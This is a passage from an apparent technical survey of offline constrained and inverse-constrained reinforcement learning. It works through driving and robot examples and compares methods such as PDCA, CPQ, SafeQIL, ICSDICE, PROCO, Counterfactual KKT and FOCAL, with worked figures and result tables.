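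C also limits the average error of a learned cost under the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this error is at most C times the root-mean-square error over the log. Suppose the learned cost is 0.5 too low in heavy traffic and exact everywhere else. Over the log, the average error is 0.005 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. Under the new policy, the average error is 0.1, just below the bound of 0.108.

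If the new policy visits a state that the logging policy never visits, the weight there is infinite and no C exists. The learner then needs another assumption, such as linearity.

Hong and colleagues cite a proof that learning can require too much data even when C is finite and the learner's candidate critics include the correct one for every policy. They therefore assume that the learner's candidate weight functions include the correct one for an optimal policy. They also require that some policy satisfy the constraints by a margin.

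Under these assumptions, their Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm (PDCA) finds a nearly optimal policy. It works with the Lagrangian,

reward + λ × (threshold − cost),

where λ is a multiplier, as in the KKT conditions. Each round has three steps:

1. The critics estimate the current policy's reward and cost from the log.
2. The algorithm updates the policy to raise the Lagrangian.
3. The algorithm sets λ to whatever lowers the Lagrangian most. With one constraint, that means the largest allowed value if the estimated cost is over the threshold, and zero if it is below.

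PDCA needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of the best reward while approximately satisfying the constraints, so halving ε takes four times as much data. If the candidate weight functions don't include an optimal policy's weights, PDCA can still do as well as any policy whose weights are included, but the number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data. To satisfy the constraint exactly, an engineer can run PDCA with a slightly stricter threshold.

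Hong and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the learner knows the cost function, so any error in a learned cost function adds to ε. They also optimise over mixtures of policies, and a mixture can satisfy the constraint on average even if one of its policies violates it. The engineer can't calculate C from the log, because C depends on where the new policies would lead. The practical way to keep C small is to consider only policies that resemble the logging policy, which also limits how much they can improve on it.

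### When actions have different effects

So far the old and new policies have driven on the same roads. If the environment also changes, the transition probabilities no longer cancel in the weight of a trip, and a log from the old environment doesn't contain the new probabilities. The engineer needs a new model or new data to predict the policy's feature expectations.

A constraint remains valid when the effects of actions change if it limits outcomes and the same outcomes remain acceptable, as in CoCoRL's tests. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but about 204 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. A rule that the car must start braking at least 40 metres before an obstacle is therefore safe on the dry road but dangerous on ice. A rule that it must stop at least 5 metres before an obstacle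 is still right on ice, although the car must be driven very differently to obey it.

A penalty is less likely than a constraint to keep working in a new setting, even if the reward stays the same. The hurried driver's dissatisfaction was (u − 0.7)² + (v − 0.5)², and a penalty of 0.2 per unit of u and v kept u + v exactly at the limit of 1. If dense traffic fixes v at 0.6, his best choice under the old penalty is u = 0.6, which brings the sum to 1.2. The constraint would limit u to 0.4, and the penalty would have to be 0.6 per unit to do the same.

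In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue et al. (2025) similarly conclude that learning a correction to the reward is simpler than learning a constraint, but that the correction may not keep the policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint can mitigate this problem. A wrong model of the environment can also distort the constraint during inference. For example, the learner may infer that the experts refused to take a shortcut that was actually impossible. Xu and Liu (2024) propose an algorithm for this problem in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*.

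### Keeping the policy close to the log

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to limit how far the new policy may depart from the logging policy. A divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for instance, is the average of ln(p_new/p_log) over the new policy's actions, and is zero when the policies are the same. The learner can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, or require the divergence to stay below a limit.

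Xu and colleagues explain why keeping a new policy close to the log can conflict with a safety constraint. If the log mixes safe and unsafe drivers, a policy close to it will copy some of the unsafe actions. Suppose half of the logged actions in some state are unsafe. If the new policy's KL divergence from the logged policy may not exceed 0.1, it must choose an unsafe action at least 28% of the time. If the safety constraint allows only 10%, no policy satisfies both limits.

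Removing the unsafe trips from the log would resolve the conflict but reduce the reward a policy could achieve. An unsafe driver may have tailgated on one road and then found a fast, safe route on the next. A good policy would combine that route with safe stretches from other trips, which it can't do if the whole trip has been removed.

A small divergence at each step can also add up to a large difference over a long trip. In the earlier example of long trips, the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.02 per step, but after 200 steps the 10,000 trips have an effective sample size of about four.

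### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), doesn't require the new policy to choose actions as often as the logging policy did. It only discourages actions that are rare or missing in the log. CPQ needs a log with a reward and a cost for every step, and a known limit on the total cost. It first trains a neural network to model which actions are common in each state, and then repeats three steps:

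1. Train a cost critic on the log, but raise its predictions for unfamiliar actions until they exceed the limit. In practice the target is 1.5 times the limit.
2. Train a reward critic that counts future reward only if the next action's predicted cost is within the limit. Otherwise it counts the future as worth zero.
3. Train the policy to maximise predicted reward, again counting actions over the cost limit as worth zero.

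With γ = 0.9, suppose the limit on the discounted total is 10 and the current step earns a reward of 1. If the next action is familiar, with a predicted reward of 8 and a predicted cost of 6, the current action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If the next action is unfamiliar, with a predicted reward of 12, CPQ raises its cost to 15 and values the current action at only 1. The learner therefore has no reason to pursue the larger prediction, which may be an error. (Zero is a pessimistic value only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.)

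CPQ rejects any safe action that the log doesn't contain. In the commuters' log, speed excess never goes above 0.3, so CPQ would reject the safe driver's style at (0.8, 0.1). Raising the costs of unfamiliar actions can also raise the costs of familiar ones near the edge of the data, so CPQ may reject some of those too. Xu and colleagues found that updating the policy with these distorted costs and a multiplier did not work well, so CPQ uses the costs only to decide which rewards to count.

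The method also detects unfamiliar actions only in states that are in the log. If the policy drifts into an unfamiliar state, both critics extrapolate. Xu and colleagues report that CPQ satisfied the constraints and outperformed all the baselines on simulated control tasks. In later tests by Hong and colleagues, PDCA generally matched or outperformed both CPQ and COptiDICE.

### Limiting the value of unfamiliar states

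CPQ can't work with a log that contains only safe demonstrations and no costs. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this case with SafeQIL, which applies pessimism to states. SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations, rather than inferring an explicit constraint.

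Where φ is high, the agent receives mostly the ordinary reward. Where it is low, the agent receives mostly a penalty, ln φ(s), which is −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the critic from valuing an unfamiliar state above the closest demonstrated one, so a large predicted reward can't easily lure the agent away from the demonstrations. An agent that strays can still earn reward by returning, so it has a reason to recover. (The paper's formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so the formula presumably has the wrong sign.)

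Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. The table gives average reward, then average cost. VICRL is an ICRL method that learns a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Task | Human demonstrators | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
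| Button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Push | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30–92% compared with the unconstrained agent, but lost most of the reward on two tasks and all of it on the other two. The human demonstrators had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, but its rewards were very low on two of them.

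It is also unclear how much the limit on values contributes to safety. When the experimenters removed it on the goal task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, while the standard deviation between runs rose from 2.7 to 14.0. Papadopoulos and Vouros take this as evidence that the limit makes the results more consistent, but the evidence is weak because each version had only three runs.

In SafeQIL, the agent acts in the environment during training, so the method isn't offline. The classifier needs examples of the agent's own states to compare with the demonstrations, and some of the agent's states will be unsafe. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

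### Finding what the experts refused

In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) use Inverse Constrained Superior Distribution Correction Estimation (ICSDICE) to learn a constraint without collecting new trajectories. They look for behaviour that earns more reward than the experts' and treat it as a sign that a constraint has been violated. They call the state-action frequencies of such behaviour a superior distribution.

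Liu and colleagues describe the objective. The learner looks for state-action frequencies d that maximise

E_d[r] − β D(d ‖ d_log),

where r is the reward, D is a divergence, and β determines how strongly the learner favours behaviour close to the log. The frequencies have to be ones that some policy could produce, and they must be zero wherever the current cost function is positive. If the result earns more than the experts, the learner assigns a positive cost to at least one state-action pair that it uses and the experts don't.

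Suppose a log describes trips across a town. A street past a school earns a reward of 8 because it is quick, the main road earns 5, and the ring road earns 3. The experts always take the main road. In the log as a whole, 10% of trips use the school street, 60% the main road and 30% the ring road. If D is the KL divergence and β is 2, the best distribution puts 39% of trips on the school street, 52% on the main road and 10% on the ring road (rounded). Its average reward is 5.97, above the experts' 5. Only the school street earns more than 5, so it must be the forbidden route. Once it has a positive cost, no remaining route earns more than the experts do.

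If β is 10, the best distribution stays so close to the log that it earns only 4.91 and does not outperform the experts. The learner therefore finds no violation, even though 10% of the trips contain one. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* describes a related dilemma in imitation learning, where existing DICE methods either assume strict coverage or add a regulariser that limits their performance.

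ICSDICE needs the experts' trips, the careless ones and a reward for every record. Quan and colleagues report that it recovered constraints accurately, outperformed the baselines and worked in high-dimensional environments. Their tests ranged from grid worlds and mazes to simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues later used ICSDICE as their main offline baseline.

ICSDICE can give up reward unnecessarily, because it will forbid the school street even if the experts just didn't know about it. It also mainly handles hard constraints, which allow no cost at all, so it isn't suited to a limit on a total, such as the rule that at most half of the cars may cross each bridge.

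A more dangerous limitation is that the learned constraint may not cover behaviour missing from the log. Suppose a towpath would earn a reward of 9, but nobody in the log drove on it. The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that includes the towpath, so the learner excludes it and never gives it a cost. A new policy without the KL restriction would take the towpath on every trip. A linear cost could also prohibit the towpath if it depends on a feature that the towpath shares with the prohibited route, such as the number of pedestrians. But the engineer can't use the log to check whether that prohibition is right, because it contains no towpath trips.

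## How can a constraint be learned when logs hold few or no hazardous states?

Careful operators have few accidents and avoid most situations where one is likely, so even very long logs of their behavior are weak evidence about danger.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a log has n steps and no violation. If every step had the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others, the probability of such a clean log would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

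(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For a million steps, the bound is 3 violations per million.

Now suppose that only 100 of those steps were in a hazardous state, such as heavy traffic on a wet road. Only these steps are evidence about the risk there, so the bound for hazardous states is about 3%. A new policy that spends 1% of its time in such states could therefore have nearly 300 violations per million steps and still be consistent with the log. Even that figure depends on the new policy acting in heavy traffic just as the logging policy did.

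The 3% figure also depends on the 100 steps being independent. If they come from only five traffic jams, a 45% chance of a violation per jam is still consistent with the log.

To bring the bound for hazardous states down to 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 independent hazardous steps without a violation. If one step in 10,000 is hazardous, we would have to log 300 million steps of driving.

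### Weights that the log leaves open

Learning a constraint also requires finding its weights, which a bound on the violation rate does not provide. In the earlier log where closeness v was always 0.2, very different weights fitted the data equally well. This happens whenever a feature always equals some value c in the log, because we can add any number d to its weight and dc to the threshold. Both sides of w · f ≤ b then change by dc for every logged driver, so the fit does not change.

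The same problem can occur when every feature varies. Suppose faster drivers always keep further back, so that u + 2v = 1 for everyone in the log, as it does for drivers at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2). Adding d to the weight on u, 2d to the weight on v and d to the threshold again changes nothing for these drivers. An analyst can find such combinations from the covariance matrix of the features, which contains their variances and how they vary together. The log can't determine the weight on a combination of features with zero variance, and it determines the weight poorly if the variance is small.

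A learner that penalises large weights will assign zero weight to a feature that never varied in the log, because any other weight increases the penalty without improving the fit. If following distance never varied, an engineer reading the fitted constraint may conclude that distance doesn't matter, when the log contains no evidence either way.

### Are there enough demonstrations?

One response is to measure the uncertainty in the learned constraint and collect more demonstrations until it is small enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and the learned constraint should be at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

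Their method uses a beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion, to describe the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. Its two parameters, each minus 1, act as counts of evidence for and against the trajectory being safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each expert demonstration and adds part of a count to each side. The method then uses the value that the fraction exceeds with the chosen confidence, rather than the distribution's average.

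At 90% confidence, if nine demonstrations count fully in favour of a trajectory and nothing counts against it, the cautious value is 0.1^(1/10), or 0.79. With 99 such demonstrations, it is 0.1^(1/100), or 0.98. The average of the distribution is much less sensitive to the number of demonstrations, rising only from 0.91 to 0.99. Training replaces the function ζ in maximum-entropy ICRL with the cautious value and chooses the network weights that make the experts' trajectories most probable.

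The user also sets a minimum reward to judge whether the demonstrations suffice. The method trains a policy under the learned constraint. If the policy's reward falls below the minimum, the demonstrations do not suffice, and the user collects more or accepts a lower confidence.

Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot. With 150 expert trajectories, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced violations and reward. At 80% confidence, the reward increased as the number of trajectories rose from 100 to 300, and the violation rate eventually fell below 20% in each case. As expected, policies with a higher required reward needed more trajectories.

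A "yes" from this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test only measures reward. A policy can earn a high reward because many demonstrations justified a looser constraint, or because the constraint is too loose by mistake. The confidence also applies to each trajectory separately, whereas an optimiser searches many trajectories and tends to find those on which the constraint is wrong. The network's counts are estimates, and the log cannot be used to check them for trajectories unlike the experts'. The method trains its policies by acting in the environment, so it needs a simulator and is not fully offline.

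### States from which it is too late

A log without violations can still contain dangerous states. The earlier car needs about 29 metres to stop from 20 metres per second on a dry road. If it is travelling at that speed 20 metres from a wall and has no room to steer, it will crash. This is a safe-but-infeasible state, in which no violation has happened yet but one can no longer be avoided.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The recording ends in a state that looks safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the supervisor hadn't stopped it. A learner that treats every state in a collision-free log as safe will permit such states.

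In the car example, if the features include squared speed, a linear constraint can exclude the states from which the car can't stop before the wall. With distance d in metres and speed s in metres per second, the car can stop in time if 0.073s² − d ≤ 0. The rule against hitting the wall is −d ≤ 0. It has the same weight on distance but none on squared speed, so it excludes no state before impact.

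The feasibility value can be used to find these states without working out the physics by hand. Let h(s) be 1 if state s violates the rule and −1 if it doesn't. For each policy, take the highest h it ever reaches from s. The feasibility value V(s) is the lowest of these maxima over all policies. It is −1 if some policy can stay safe forever from s and 1 if none can.

A learner can approximate this value from single steps with

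Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a, and V(s′) is the lowest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′. A state counts as feasible if its value is zero or less.

The discount factor γ limits how early the learner can detect an unavoidable violation. If the violation is k steps away, the formula gives V = 2γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.9, V is 0.8 one step before the violation and 0.06 six steps before. Seven steps before, V is −0.04, so the learner wrongly classifies the state as feasible. With γ = 0.99, V stays positive up to 68 steps before the violation.

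If the log contains no violations, h is −1 at every logged state and the formula gives −1 everywhere. The learner then classifies every state as feasible, including the one with the car 20 metres from the wall. To classify that state correctly, it needs examples of what happens next.

### Simulating the missing violations

Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation (PROCO), the method of Xue and colleagues, produces these examples by simulation. Someone must first state in words what counts as a violation, such as touching an obstacle. PROCO then works out from which states a violation is unavoidable. It has five steps:

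1. Train several models on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Give a language model a description of the measurements, the rule in words and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. The language model writes a cost function that marks each state as safe or unsafe.
3. Test the cost function on at most 100 recorded unsafe transitions, all of which it must mark as unsafe. Also check that the share of the safe log it marks as unsafe lies within a preset range. If it fails, return the results to the language model and ask for another version.
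4. Simulate short continuations from logged states, using the current policy with random noise added to its actions. Keep only those that reach a state marked as unsafe.
5. Learn the feasibility value from the log and the simulated violations, taking the worst prediction of the several models for each simulated step. An existing offline algorithm then trains the policy with this value as its measure of cost.

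The algorithm still learns rewards from the log alone. When the experimenters also used the simulated steps to learn rewards and train the policy, the policy remained safe but received much less reward.

The third step has the clean-record problem on a smaller scale. If a cost function correctly marks 100 out of 100 violations, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of violations of the same kind. A function that passes on 100 collisions with pillars could still ignore pedestrians. The 3% figure also assumes that the function was fixed before the test, but PROCO revises it after each failure, so a pass is weaker evidence. If no version passes within the allowed number of attempts, PROCO uses the best one it has.

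The cost function has to be stricter than the rule because prediction errors accumulate. Suppose each predicted step can put up to a fraction ε of the probability on the wrong states. From a theorem by Xue and colleagues, the feasibility value of a state k steps before a certain violation is then at least

2γᵏ(1 − kε) − 1.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, this is positive only up to nine steps before the violation, instead of 68. A cost function that marks states as unsafe before the real violation shortens the distance the models have to predict. (The published theorem uses the KL divergence in place of ε, which makes the loss look too small. A KL divergence of 0.02 can correspond to an ε of about 0.1.)

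### PROCO on Safety-Gymnasium

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public benchmark of simulated robots. In 12 of them, a robot presses buttons, reaches goals or pushes objects among hazards. The other five have speed limits. They removed all unsafe data from existing logs but kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function. They added PROCO to three offline algorithms, LSPC, CAPS and FISOR. FISOR already uses a feasibility value, but learns it from recorded violations.

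| Algorithm | Average cost alone | Average cost with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward alone | Average reward with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The costs in the table are totals per episode divided by 10, and a task counts as safe if the result is at most 1. A policy counted as safe could therefore still have a total cost of 10 per episode, although the stated aim was zero. Imitating the clean logs also failed, with an average cost of 4.44 and no safe tasks, so removing the violations from a log is evidently not enough to make a policy that imitates it safe.

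Safety improved greatly, but the policies lost at least half of their reward. Some of this loss was inevitable because the original policies earned part of their reward by breaking the rules. PROCO also made a few results worse. On the walking robot with a speed limit, it raised the cost of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08 and the cost of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83. A theorem in the paper shows that adding PROCO can lower a logged state's feasibility value only if the value stays positive. This prevents one kind of error in the value but doesn't guarantee a safer policy.

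Each part of the method seems to contribute to safety, which declined when the experimenters removed the simulated violations, the instruction to be strict or the checks on the cost function. Longer simulations made little difference on the speed-limit tasks but reduced safety on the others, where the dynamics are harder to learn. GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 led to less safe policies.

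The logs were probably more helpful than logs from careful operators would be. They came from policies that broke the rules, and after the unsafe data was deleted, many states close to the hazards remained for the models to learn from. If the logging policy had always kept well away from obstacles, the models would have had to extrapolate.

### Simulating what the experts could have done

Counterfactual KKT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs neither a rule stated in words nor recorded violations. Like Chou and colleagues' method, it assumes that a trajectory better than the expert's must have broken a rule. But it learns a model of how actions affect the environment from the experts' trajectories instead of requiring a known one.

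The method takes 24 consecutive steps of an expert's trip, adds random noise to each action and simulates the result. It also simulates the expert's original actions with the same model, so it compares two simulations. Each simulation's score is its discounted reward plus an estimate of the future reward from its last state. If the noisy version scores higher, the learner treats it as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues justify this with a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the altered version scores higher but obeys the rule at all 24 steps. There are two possibilities:

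- If no permitted way of continuing from its last state exists, its future reward counts as minus infinity, so it can't have scored higher.
- If one does exist, we can join the altered steps to the best permitted continuation. The result is a permitted trip that earns more than the expert's from the same starting state, so the expert's trip wasn't the best.

Either way there is a contradiction, so the altered trajectory must violate the constraint somewhere. The proof assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one, and that the model and the estimate of future reward are exact.

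Human experts seldom meet the first assumption. The hurried driver, whose ideal is (0.7, 0.5), does best within the rule at (0.6, 0.4). Suppose that out of habit he drives at (0.5, 0.3). A simulated trip at (0.55, 0.35) is permitted and suits him better than the trip he took, so the learner will treat it as unsafe and learn a constraint stricter than the true one.

The estimate of future reward is also inexact, but in one case this helps. The learner fits the estimate to the experts' trips, which never end in a hopeless state, so it may predict a good future for a car that is about to hit a wall, when the correct value is minus infinity. If so, the learner will correctly treat this safe-but-infeasible state as unsafe, even though the collision comes after the 24 simulated steps.

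In tests on simulated robots, at least 92% of the altered versions that the method selected contained a violation, but it could come late. On the robot with a position limit, none of the selected versions broke the limit at the first simulated step, and 83% broke it at the last. Because training raises the average constraint value over all 24 steps, it also moves the values of some harmless early states towards the unsafe range.

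### Finding the threshold

The simulated violations help rank states from safe to unsafe, but they don't determine the threshold between the two. When Zhang and colleagues trained a constraint on these violations alone, it rejected every transition in a second dataset, although 26% to 77% of those transitions were permitted, depending on the task. The full method therefore also uses the experts' steps. It requires the constraint to permit those steps, approximately satisfy the KKT conditions at them and stay close to its threshold there.

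Training on the experts' steps alone instead gave a constraint that was too lenient on four of five tasks. The share of transitions it permitted differed from the true share by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 53 for training on simulated violations alone and 12 for training on both. The constraint trained on both permitted too few transitions on all five tasks, but some of those it permitted were unsafe because it ranked states imperfectly. Averaged over the tasks, it gave an unsafe state a higher value than a safe one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

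Zhang and colleagues compared constraint learners' predictions of the unsafe region in four simulated mazes. For each maze, Counterfactual KKT had about 30,000 safe expert transitions. ICSDICE, which looks for rewarding behaviour that the experts avoided, had the same data plus 7,000 transitions that could include violations. The score was the overlap between the true and predicted unsafe regions, divided by their combined area. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425.

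This score measures only how well a method ranks grid points by constraint value. For every method, the experimenters marked the 15% of points with the highest values as unsafe, regardless of the threshold the method had learned. Adding 100 to every value could therefore make the learned constraint classify the whole maze as unsafe without changing the score. Because the percentage is fixed, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.75 if the true unsafe region covers 20% of a maze.

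A planner also violated the constraint less often when it used the regions learned by Counterfactual KKT (4–9% of steps, depending on the maze) than when it used those learned by ICSDICE (14–21%). Even with the true regions, up to 6% of steps were violations, because the controller cut across corners.

### Results on simulated robots

The next tests used five robot tasks with hidden limits. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 from poorer policies. The table gives the average number of violations per 1,000-step episode. In the last column, the learner estimated the reward function from recorded rewards instead of being given it.

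| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT, estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks when it used the true reward, but it lost this advantage on two of them when it used an estimated reward. The KKT conditions depend on the slope of the reward, and an estimate can match the recorded rewards closely while having the wrong slopes. Training the estimate to match the true slopes as well reduced violations on all five tasks, but someone who has to estimate the reward is unlikely to know its true slopes.

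The tests also used some unsafe data. Counterfactual KKT learned the constraint from safe trips only, but the experimenters then took the 200,000 transitions from poorer policies, removed the transitions that the constraint rejected, and trained the final policies on the rest. An operator with only safe trips would have to train the policy some other way.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a separate method for constraints whose form is known, which minimises the KKT residual instead of using simulated alternatives. It had to find a single threshold from one expert trip. On one ant task, the robot's position had to stay above −3.0, and the method returned −2.05. This limit is too strict, since it forbids safe positions between −3.0 and −2.05. The method requires the demonstration to satisfy the learned limit, so the expert can't have gone below −2.05 on that trip. A version of ICSDICE that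 was given the same form returned −3.99, which would let the robot go almost one unit past the true limit. The KKT method was much closer on the other three tasks, returning −2.98 on one where the true limit was also −3.0.

### A few violations instead of none

Many logs do contain some violations, and a method that learns directly from these doesn't have to simulate any. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning (FOCAL), which learns a feasibility value from recorded costs, with h equal to 25 for a violation and −1 otherwise. By the same calculation as before, the large value of 25 lets FOCAL detect an unavoidable violation up to 324 steps ahead when γ is 0.99, if its estimates are exact.

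FOCAL trains a policy to stay close to the logged actions. It also pushes the policy towards higher reward at logged steps it classifies as feasible, and towards a lower feasibility value at those it classifies as infeasible. When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those classified as infeasible and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest feasibility value.

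To test FOCAL with fewer violations, Keswani and colleagues trained it on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost, for three robots with speed limits. The last two columns give the reward of the resulting policies, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the full log.

| Robot | Trajectories kept | Average cost of a kept trajectory | Reward with full log | Reward with lowest-cost 20% |
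|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 449 | 10.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 448 | 18.87 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 499 | 10.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The policies had zero cost on all three robots, but the test only reduced coverage of the hazardous states and did not eliminate it. Fewer than 3% of the original trajectories had no violations, which was too few for training, so the reduced logs still contained many violations. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the ant's log had about 4,700 unsafe steps, compared with the 100 that PROCO uses.

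Those remaining violations probably matter. In the tests of PROCO, FISOR learned the same kind of feasibility value from logs with no violations and had costs of 10.47, 3.23 and 16.13 on these three robots. The two methods train their policies differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even with the full log, FOCAL misses some danger. On three other tasks, Keswani and colleagues examined steps that came before a violation and found that FOCAL had classified between 12.5% and 25.7% of the chosen actions as feasible. Some of these actions may have been recoverable at the time, since the violation also depended on what the policy did next.

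### How errors reach the constraint

Each method uses a different source of information to make up for the missing hazardous states, and a mistake in that source can make the constraint too strict or too lenient.

| Method | Source of the missing information | Too strict if | Too lenient if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-aware ICRL | More demonstrations, with a known reward | The demonstrations are few | The network wrongly treats an unfamiliar trip as similar to the experts' |
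| PROCO | A rule in words and a learned model | The cost function is too cautious | The rule omits a hazard, or the model predicts an escape that isn't possible |
| Counterfactual KKT | The experts' known reward and a learned model | The experts could have done better within the rule | Breaking the rule brings no extra reward |
| FOCAL | The violations left in the log | It overestimates the danger of safe actions | A kind of violation is missing from the log |

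The sources also differ in how they help determine a weight that the logs leave undetermined. If every logged driver keeps v at 0.2, both PROCO and Counterfactual KKT can simulate trips with v at 0.6. PROCO then uses the rule in words to classify these trips as safe or unsafe, so its weight on closeness will be right if the rule is right about closeness. Counterfactual KKT uses the reward instead. If following closely doesn't raise a simulated trip's reward, the weight on closeness will remain undetermined.

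A bad model can affect the two methods in opposite ways, even though both rely on a model learned from mostly safe data. Suppose every driver in the log brakes gently, slowing by at most 2 metres per second each second. Cars can do this on both dry road and packed snow, so the log is consistent with either surface. The model may predict that a driver who brakes hard can stop from 20 metres per second within 29 metres, as on a dry road. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car needs 68 metres.

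For a car 40 metres from an obstacle on snow, PROCO's simulations will include a successful emergency stop, so PROCO will classify the state as feasible even though the car can no longer stop in time. In Counterfactual KKT's simulations, a driver who brakes later than the experts did also stops in time, and arrives sooner. If the reward is higher for arriving early, the method will classify late braking as unsafe. This is correct on snow, but would rule out a safe manoeuvre on a dry road. The two methods will give different results for hard braking, and an engineer who runs both can test which is right with a few emergency stops on a closed track.

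## When do logged outcomes misstate what is dangerous?

A log that correctly records every crash can still make a safe habit look dangerous. One possible cause is a confounder missing from the log, such as fog.

### Slow drivers in fog

Suppose fog makes drivers slow down and also causes crashes, but the log doesn't record the weather. The table breaks down 2,000 trips, half of them in fog.

| Weather | Fast trips | Crashes on fast trips | Slow trips | Crashes on slow trips |
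|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Fog | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) |

Driving slowly halves the crash risk in both kinds of weather. But the learner has only the totals in the bottom row, where slow trips end in a crash more than twice as often as fast ones. A linear fit will therefore estimate that driving slowly adds 5.3 percentage points of crash risk. The slow trips crashed more often because 90% of them were in fog, compared with 10% of the fast trips.

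To find the real effect of speed, we compare the crash rates that would result if a policy imposed one speed on every trip. Driving fast on every trip would give a crash rate of 11%, the average of 2% and 20%, while driving slowly would give 5.5%, the average of 1% and 10%. So slowing down lowers the average risk by 5.5 percentage points.

If the constraint limits the risk of a crash to 6%, an engineer who relies on the log will wrongly approve a policy that always drives fast, with an apparent risk of 3.8%, and wrongly reject one that always drives slowly, with an apparent risk of 9.1%.

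The 9.1% is still the right estimate of crash risk for an insurer who knows only that a driver chose to go slowly, because that choice is evidence of fog. Once a policy sets the speed without regard to the weather, a low speed is no longer evidence of fog. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls this the difference between "seeing" and "doing".

### The omitted-variable formula

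Fog affects both speed and crashes, and speed also affects crashes. A fit that leaves out fog therefore adds the association that fog creates between speed and crashes to the effect of speed itself.

For a linear model, we can calculate the result exactly. Suppose that

Y = α + βA + δU + noise,

where Y is the outcome, A is the recorded feature, U is the unrecorded factor, and the noise is unrelated to A and U. If the learner fits Y using only A, the coefficient approaches

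β + δκ

as the log grows, where κ is the slope from a regression of U on A. The extra term, δκ, is the omitted-variable bias. (With several recorded features, κ is the coefficient of A in a regression of U on all of them.)

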